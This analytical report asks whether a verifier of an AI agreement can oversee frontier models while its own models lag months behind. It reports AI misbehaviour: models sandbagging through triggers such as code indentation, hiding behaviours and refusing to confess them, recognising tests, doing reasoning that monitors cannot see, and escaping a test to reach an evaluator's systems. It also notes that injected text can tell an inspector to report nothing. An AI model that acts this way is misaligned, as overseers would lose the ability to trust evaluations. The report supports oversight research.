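A developer can also manipulate an inspector by planting text in its own files that tells the inspector to report nothing. Cankaya lists this as an unsolved problem and asks whether inspectors will gain as much from AI progress as the systems they inspect. A lagging verifier's inspector has probably gained less, at least at any given moment, because it misses the latest progress.

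The hashes commit the developer to its records, so the verifier can also demand the same data again later and check it with newer models. A developer would have to hide its violation from those future models too. If the total lag stays at ten months, as in the middle case, the verifier would have a model as strong as today's best in about ten months. A lag would then delay many detections instead of preventing them. Late detection may be enough to deter a developer that fears the penalty, but it can't prevent a model from being used for most of a year before the violation is found.

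### Recognising an idea that is new

Inspectors can most easily enforce rules that describe what is forbidden. A ban on research towards more capable AI is harder to enforce, because it also covers ideas that nobody has described yet.

Such ideas can take little compute to develop. Scher cites an estimate that around half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight high-end chips, too few for any known method to detect reliably. An idea may also be just a few lines of code. Many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, so even the researchers often can't tell early on which will matter. A reviewer with a frontier model would face much of the same difficulty, so the verifier's lag matters less for early research than it first appears.

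For this reason, one of the most useful checks comes later, when someone tries an idea at large scale. Scher suggests that developers submit every training run on monitored clusters for review, along with its code. An automated reviewer would check that every method is already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. A team could still test ideas on a few hidden chips, but it couldn't use them in a large monitored run without showing them to the reviewer.

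A lagging model with a good catalogue could tell fairly well whether a method is already known. Without the catalogue, it would flag every method invented since its training. A halt would help, because few legitimate methods would be added to the catalogue. A lag does more harm when the model has to decide whether an unfamiliar method is irrelevant, because that takes an understanding of where the field is going.

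Even a complete catalogue of methods may not show what they can do in combination, as the first reasoning models illustrate. Reinforcement learning was decades old when OpenAI released o1-preview in 2024, and researchers had been asking models to write out their steps since 2022. A reviewer who looked up each method would have found nothing new, although combining them at scale changed what models could do. In the oversight experiments, judges from late 2024 badly underestimated models trained this way. A verifier could likewise underestimate a method that it had read and approved.

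Scher also considers having developers register research plans in advance, which would require only modest ability from the verifier's models. Registration would mostly prevent accidents, but a developer caught doing unregistered work could no longer call it a misunderstanding. Improvements to training data are hard to recognise, so Scher considers cruder rules, such as a limit on AI-generated text, which inspectors could check with detection software. Crude rules suit a lagging verifier because they replace a judgement about importance with a measurement, but they also forbid some harmless work and leave gaps that a clever developer could exploit.

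Reading everything that AI models do for their users is the most demanding of these checks. Users or the models could disguise research as permitted work, and a weaker verifier model would be easier to deceive. Scher also thinks this check gives high confidence only if it covers nearly all chips, since running a model takes relatively few.

### The hacking jump of April 2026

A lag can also leave a verifier unaware of what frontier models can do. The best-documented case is hacking, where the open-weight models UK AISI tested had not reproduced the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Even Kimi K3, released in July, fell well short of the strongest closed models.

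If a verifier in May 2026 had known about AI hacking only from running V4 Pro, it would have seen the model get stuck well before the end of an attack on UK AISI's simulated company network. It might reasonably have concluded that AI models could find flaws and carry out parts of an attack, but still needed a skilled person to finish one. The verifier could then have approved the release of a model that completes whole attacks, with safeguards designed for a much weaker model.

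The verifier's tests could also have misled it. A tester who matches tasks to its own model's ability will choose many that the model solves about half the time. On CAISI's scale of general ability, GPT-5.5 had 12.5 times V4 Pro's odds of success, so it would solve about 93% of those tasks. A still stronger model, with three times GPT-5.5's odds, would solve about 97%. On a 70-task test, the two stronger models' scores would differ by about three tasks, a gap that chance could easily hide. The verifier would learn that the frontier was well ahead of its own model but not by how much.

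This blind spot probably lasted about half a year, until Epoch AI's October tests showed that GLM-5.3 was a capable attacker. UK AISI describes the time before open-weight models catch up as a chance for defenders to prepare. Defenders can use that time only if someone has noticed the new ability by the time the period begins.

UK AISI did notice, even though it has no frontier model of its own, because it tested the closed models directly. Its narrow tasks range from some that a person without hacking experience could solve to others that usually require more than ten years of it. Experts also built the simulated network. These tests measure models against human skill, so they remain useful when a model moves far ahead of anything the tester can run. They are also inexpensive. At list prices, a full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

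This is a strong reply to the worry about blind spots. A verifier can measure a frontier model's hacking ability without owning an equally strong model if it has access to the frontier model and knows what human experts can do.

### What direct testing can miss

Tests built by human experts become less reliable as AI goes beyond what those experts have done. Experts know what a successful attack on a network looks like and can build a test for it. In cryptography they can name the target, but no one knows beforehand whether an attack exists or how long a model would need to find it. In July 2026, about three months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that its researchers had used the model to significantly weaken HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. They also found a new way to attack a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type.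 A verifier that tested Mythos Preview for a few days in April could easily have recorded a high score in hacking and missed its ability to find new cryptographic attacks.

Weak elicitation is a more ordinary limit. If the verifier's own AI model runs the experiments, it may not find the tools or strategies that bring out a stronger model's best work. The verifier also needs the developer to switch off safeguards that would block dangerous tasks, though with an open-weight model it can deal with refusals itself. When V4 Pro refused some of UK AISI's hacking tasks, for example, UK AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

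A tested model may also recognise the test and behave better than usual, or deliberately do worse on dangerous tasks, which would mislead the verifier. This is one reason Scher treats test scores only as grounds for further investigation. A lag probably makes the problem worse, because if the verifier's model writes the test scenarios, it may leave signs of artificiality that it can't detect but a stronger model can.

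Models also cheat in tests. UK AISI once misconfigured a hacking test so that no model could solve it. The model being tested kept trying, and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach UK AISI's own systems. This set off a security alert. A verifier that looked only at final scores might mistake successful cheating for skill, or miss the cheating, which is often the more important finding.

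Reading a model's written reasoning has been one of the best ways to catch such conduct. Many models write out their plans before they act, and a weaker model can often follow a plain-language plan that it couldn't have devised. The judge then has something to check against, which helped weaker judges in the oversight experiments.

That source of evidence is becoming less dependable. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, finds that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), finds that some are weakening faster than UK AISI expected in May. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the findings, gives an example. Earlier models could solve mathematics problems without written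 working only if the problems would take a strong contest student up to about 6 minutes. GPT-6 Astra solved some this way that would take about 40 minutes.

As models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, a verifier has to infer their intentions from their actions, which is likely to be harder with a weaker model. UK AISI describes the usual arrangement as one frontier model monitoring another, so a verifier with a ten-month lag would start at a disadvantage. An agreement could require developers to keep their models' reasoning readable, which is one of Cankaya's example rules. The verifier could check that a model writes down its reasoning, but checking that it left nothing important out would be harder.

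The effect extends beyond tests. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which introduces a study based on 25 expert interviews, covers audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after an incident. A verifier might do all three, and unwritten reasoning would leave each with less evidence.

Direct testing also depends on access at the right time. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A verifier that tests models shortly before release would miss weeks or months of internal use. The tests can also be dangerous. In August 2026 UK AISI reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, and it paused its highest-risk hacking tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*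 (2026) says it could resume most testing only in late September, after it had restricted internet access and begun monitoring tests as they ran. During such a pause, a verifier would have only its own models and the developer's information to rely on.

### Whether a lag is tolerable

The case for tolerating a lag is that checking is usually easier than doing, and much of the evidence supports it. Recomputation and machine-checked proofs work at any lag, and weaker judges often did well in the oversight experiments when they had something to check an answer against. A verifier can also reread records later with better models, and a cheating developer has to escape detection each time. For abilities that people already have, expert tests can substitute for a frontier model.

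The case against is that the verifier doesn't know what to test for. It can check an attack on encryption once someone shows it one, but it has nothing to check if a developer keeps the attack secret. Having its models read more won't reveal a violation they can't recognise, and better models ten months later may come too late. UK AISI's tests caught the jump in hacking ability because experts had spent years working out what to measure. The verifier wouldn't have that preparation for an ability nobody has seen before.

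Whether the objection is right depends mostly on the agreement's rules. If the rules limit things that inspectors can count or match to a list, such as chips, training computation or approved models, a lag of a year is tolerable and even two years might be. If the rules forbid dangerous abilities or promising research, the objection is right, and a year is already too long for the verifier to rely on its own models. It would need direct access to frontier models and people who know where to look. Such rules are safest when paired with a measurable limit, such as a limit on large training runs alongside a ban on new research. A halt makes the problem easier while it holds, because the frontier stops advancing and the verifier has time to learn what existing models can do.

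The table below rates each job by judgement, not measurement. The lags are total lags, so the three-month column assumes a shorter lag than the low case for an open-weight model, which is 4.5 months. As a rough guide, if the frontier model solves a task 99% of the time, a model three months behind would solve it about 98% of the time. At the two rates of progress in CAISI's scores, a model 12 months behind would solve it between 74% and 92% of the time, and one 24 months behind between 7% and 56%. The ratings assume that the verifier has some human experts and that the developer cooperates with direct tests.

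| Job | 3 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing a declared run or checking a list of approved models | Works | Works | Works |
| Running a machine check on a proof | Works | Works | Works |
| Confirming that a formal statement matches the published claim | Mostly reliable | Needs an expert's review | Mostly work for experts |
| Telling training from ordinary use in chip records | Reliable | Reliable | Probably reliable |
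| Finding violations that the rules describe in code and logs | Good | Useful, with many misses and false alarms | Obvious cases only |
| Finding flaws that a stronger model hid on purpose | About half | Between one in ten and a half | Few |
| Recognising a new and important research idea | Partial | Poor without a catalogue of known methods | Very poor |
| Testing a frontier model with tests that experts wrote | Good | Good, but may understate its abilities | Experts must do most of the work |
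| Following a frontier model's written reasoning | Good | Fair on short tasks | Poor |
| Predicting new abilities from the verifier's own models | Fair | Poor | Almost no use |

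## What can make up for a lag

A verifier that can't shorten its lag can still partly make up for it by running its model many times, giving the model a smaller problem, training it for inspection, studying the inspected model's internals, or hiring people who know the field. Some of these gains can be roughly converted into months of lag, but nobody has run the comparisons needed to convert the others.

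### Running the model more often

The formula for sampling a developer's records also shows how much repeated attempts help. If a model solves a task with probability p on each try, its chance of solving the task at least once in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

On tasks that the frontier model solves half the time, a model 8.5 months behind succeeds about 7.4% of the time, and a model a year behind about 2.8%. A verifier 8.5 months behind needs about nine tries to match the frontier model's 50% chance, and one a year behind needs about 25. The number of tries grows exponentially with the lag, because each month of progress multiplies the frontier model's odds. The table uses the slower and faster rates of progress in CAISI's scores.

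| Lag | Tries for an even chance, slower progress | Tries for an even chance, faster progress |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 | 5 |
| 10 months | 5 | 14 |
| 12 months | 7 | 25 |
| 24 months | 55 | About 860 |

Most of these numbers of runs are affordable. UK AISI put the price of a long run, in which a model may use 100 million tokens to attack a simulated company network, at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Twenty-five such runs would cost about $1,150 with GLM-5.2 and $30 with V4 Pro. On tasks that both models in a comparison always solved, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task against $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 against $15.17 for Opus 4.6. These figures use the developers' list prices, and a verifier that ran the models on its own computers would have different costs.

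The table's weak point is its assumption that the tries are independent, so its numbers are minimums. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32, but then stalled, however much of the remaining budget it spent. If a model has no chance of getting past a step, p is zero and more runs add cost without improving the odds. A 7% success rate can also be an average over a few tasks that the model always solves and many that it never does. Similarly, GPT-5 always failed on about a third of METR's medium-length tasks.

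Only one source gives a figure that converts extra effort into months. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* summarises a study of AI models' time horizons, meaning how long a hacking task they can complete. OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours, which rose to 10.5 hours when the researchers reran its failed tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens. Hacking time horizons in the study have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so this 3.4-fold increase equals about ten months of progress. At the four-month doubling time for general tasks, it would equal about seven months.

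That figure probably overstates the method's benefit, since the researchers reran only the failures and kept every lucky success. It also comes from a closed model, and GLM-5.2's stall suggests that an open-weight model might gain less. Buying more tokens closes the gap to a frontier model on an ordinary budget, but it doesn't help against a developer that spends just as heavily.

Repeated attempts also help only if the verifier can recognise a right answer. Suppose its check accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, about 95% of the answers that pass the check are right, but if the model is right 3% of the time, only about 38% of them are. A lagging verifier therefore needs a more accurate check than a verifier at the frontier. A computer proof checker, a program's test suite, or running an attack to see whether it works may be accurate enough.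 No such check exists for whether a research plan would advance general capabilities, so 25 tries at that question would mostly produce opinions that the verifier can't reliably check.

### Giving the model a smaller problem

When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in its Firefox browser, the corrected code becomes public some time before users receive the update. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Epoch AI), Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 only what was public when each Firefox version came out, and up to 48 hours. The model produced a working attack on each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, once in 12 hours. The published fix showed the model where in a very large program to look. Before these models existed, such work took a lot of time and expertise.

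The pointer wasn't enough for the attacks on the newest versions, which also relied on a second flaw that nobody had published. Ament and colleagues spent about $100,000 trying the same approach on Google's Chrome browser, and it failed. They spent a similar total on Firefox, but only about $1,000 on each of the six successful attacks. Most of the money went on building a realistic test environment and on early experiments, and a verifier that narrowed a task for its own model should expect a similar split.

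We can't tell how many months of lag the pointer made up for, because Ament and colleagues did not report a run of GLM-5.3 without the fixes. The model might have done some of the work without them. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis from Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judge it strong at building complete attacks by itself, as Claude Mythos Preview had been in April, four months before GLM-5.3 came out. Anthropic sells a competing model with stricter safeguards, so it has some interest in that conclusion.

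A verifier could narrow its own tasks in the same way by requiring developers to list every change to their training code since the last inspection. Its model would then read a few hundred lines instead of the whole program. FormalJudge narrows the task differently, by having a small model only extract facts and an ordinary program apply the rules. But Mozilla published its fixes honestly, whereas a developer that breaks the rules would leave the forbidden change off the list or describe it as something harmless. The verifier would then need someone else, such as a whistleblower, to name the project or the file. Such a tip may help a lagging verifier more than it helps one with frontier models, which has a better chance of finding the file unaided.

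### Training a model for inspection

Developers already train open-weight models for particular kinds of work. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Chinese companies are tuning their models for hacking. In Z.ai's own tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3, released a few weeks earlier, had scored less than half as high as the top American models on the same benchmark. But on a broader hacking index, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the frontier, no closer than UK AISI had found GLM-5.2 to be. The tuning may have helped mostly on tasks like the ones Z.ai trained for.

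Moonshot's K3.1 Pro allows a cleaner comparison, since the company trained it both with and without material on cyberattacks. The difference was equivalent to about a month of Moonshot's progress. A verifier might gain more than a month by training heavily on one narrow job, such as reading training code for undeclared methods. Comparing an open-weight model trained for compliance work with general models released later would settle this, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

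Researchers have come closer to the inspection job by training a model to report on itself. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made about 600 copies of Llama 3.3 with known planted habits, such as introducing errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained one small add-on that makes any of the copies describe its habit. They tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours and not to confess them. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With the add-on, one of the guesses was right 59% of the time, against 53% with the next-best tool.

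That improvement multiplies the odds of success by about 1.3, roughly as much as a month of frontier progress does on CAISI's tasks. The add-on may be worth less than a month, because *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports 58% success for a much simpler tool on the same benchmark, and the add-on's lead over that tool may be only one percentage point.

The add-on should improve as the model under inspection does, whatever the verifier's own models can do, because it uses the inspected model's abilities. When Shenoy and colleagues built versions for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, they drew out a correct description 38% of the time from a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 77% of the time from one with 14 billion. However, the add-on worked much less well on behaviours that were already in the model before the researchers made their training copies, with correct reports falling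 from 22–26% of answers to 8–10%. A verifier that receives a finished model from a developer would be in that position.

### Access to internals and training data

Researchers measure the value of access with auditing games, in which one team plants a hidden property in a model and others try to find it. In a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, the model had learned to exploit errors in its reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. The model's makers had invented a scientific paper listing 52 such errors, including giving recipes higher scores if they contained chocolate. They trained the model on documents about the paper, then to act on 47 of the errors and conceal that it was doing so. Four human teams with different levels of access searched for the hidden objective, and three found it.

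AI agents have since played the same game. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent won 13% of the time and often lost because it fixated on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Four independent tries with a perfect check on the answers would give 43%, so running many agents probably helped much less than the same number of such tries would have. The agents benefited most from a search tool for the training data and from interpretability tools, which turn a model's internal activity into something readable.

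Developers may refuse to hand over training data, but a newer method can work without it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of the inspected model to describe the model's internal state in words, and a second copy to rebuild that state from the words alone. A description scores well only if it contains enough information to rebuild the state. Agents using this tool found the root cause of the planted behaviour without seeing any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed.

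The tool's descriptions are often wrong in detail. Given a text about a historical dynasty, for example, it may name a king whom the text never mentions, so an auditor has to look for recurring themes. The results also depend on which part of the network the tool reads. Still, a lagging verifier would gain a tool built from the frontier model itself. The verifier would need the developer's permission to copy and train that model, presumably inside the neutral data centre.

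More access does not always help. Agents that could search only the early training data, where the invented paper was, did better than agents that could search all the training data. The agents with full access assumed that the fault came from the later stages and spent their time there.

AuditBench compares many auditing tools. An agent that could only chat with the inspected model named its hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. With a tool in which a second model writes many varied openings for the inspected model to continue, the agent succeeded in 58%. That multiplies the odds of success by about 2.5, roughly the effect of three to five months of frontier progress on CAISI's tasks. The conversion is crude because nobody knows whether skill at auditing grows at the same rate as skill at those tasks. Tools that read the model's internals helped less, and honesty steering, which pushes the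 model's internal state towards honesty, lowered the rate to 22%.

These gains depended heavily on how the makers had planted the behaviour. The tool that reached 58% overall succeeded in 83% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, even after the tougher of two kinds of training against confession. On models that had learned it from example conversations and had the same tougher training, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve lowered it. A developer that wanted to deceive a verifier would try to make its model at least as hard to investigate as these.

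AuditBench does not test a lag, because the investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, was newer than the Llama models it examined, but it does suggest one way a lag would hurt. The agent never used the text-continuation tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it without the second model's help. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to use such tools better, so an older agent would probably benefit less from the same access.

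### Finding abilities that a model hides

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, would undermine any rule that limits a model's capabilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a game at UK AISI to test whether auditors could detect it. One team prepared five models, two of which were versions of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters that hid some of their ability by imitating a model with 8 billion. One, called Cedar, did this on most tasks. The other, Oak, did it only on hacking tasks, and only when its tool descriptions used the usual four-space indentation. Two of the other three models had odd habits, such as switching languages in the middle of reasoning, to attract false suspicion. The third was a small model with extra layers added to make it look larger.

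Three or four auditors spent 160 person-hours on the five models without being allowed to train them. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and examined the models' internals, but classified only one model correctly. They were confident that only Cedar was fit to deploy. They then spent another 80 hours with permission to train the models. This time they caught Cedar and cleared one of the honest models, but they misjudged Oak and finished with two of the five correct.

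Training on one correct worked example of the task later restored the full ability of both sandbagging models. The auditors had run out of time to try this with Oak on hacking. Examples from other tasks did not work. A single example also sometimes raised an honest model's score, so the method cannot reliably prove that a model was hiding ability.

A verifier may not need that proof. If the agreement limits what a model can do, only the score after training matters, whether the model was concealing its ability or had never learned to show it. The gain can't be stated as a fixed number of months, because it depends on how much the model hides. It may also be smaller in practice, because models that learned to underperform until they see a password may be easier to unlock than a model with its own reasons to hold back, and every task in the game had a clear right answer. Taylor and colleagues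 also took their examples from Claude Opus 4.1, a stronger model than the ones under test, while a lagging verifier would have no such model and would need people to write the examples.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use training to look for hidden behaviour instead of hidden ability. They train a small random share of a model's adjustable parameters on blatant examples of a behaviour they suspect. A model that already behaves that way in some unusual situation picks up the behaviour with far fewer trained parameters than a model that doesn't. Alibaba's Qwen3.6, for instance, sometimes pretends to have run computer code. When 5% of its parameters were trained, this behaviour reached 64% of the level that full training produced, while angry outbursts and recommendations of hard drugs reached 0%.

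With this method, the auditor has to guess the behaviour but not the situation that triggers it, and a rough guess may be enough. The method separated seven AuditBench models from an unaltered one using examples that were related to each model's hidden behaviour but did not match it exactly. However, Kane and colleagues had chosen models that showed their behaviour clearly, and they did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit. An older model could probably do the grading, since the examples are blatant, but it might be worse at thinking of the right behaviours to test.

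### Human experts

People can supply what several of these methods lack. They can write the worked example, narrow the problem, or recognise a right answer among 25 attempts. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes a rapid improvement in finding real flaws in the browser both to much better models and to engineers who got much better at directing them, running them at scale and filtering out the noise. Mozilla doesn't separate the two effects, so the engineers' share can't be converted into months of lag. AI developers can make the same gain, since their own engineers are learning these techniques.

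Results from Anthropic's auditing agents suggest that agents do better when a person tells them what to look for. When researchers named a behaviour and asked an agent to build a test for it, the test separated models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. When an agent had to discover a hidden objective unaided, it succeeded in 13% of runs. The tasks differ in other ways, so only part of the difference is due to the instruction. A third agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it did so by producing many suspicious transcripts for a person to read.

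Experts' time limits how much they can make up for a lag. The sandbagging auditors spent 240 person-hours on five models, or 48 hours each, and still got most of them wrong. A verifier with 20 experts who each worked 1,600 hours a year could spend that long on about 670 models or model versions, but the same people would also have to review safety cases, investigate alarms and write new tests. Adding staff would not help much with abilities that no expert has yet seen, because nobody could write the worked example.
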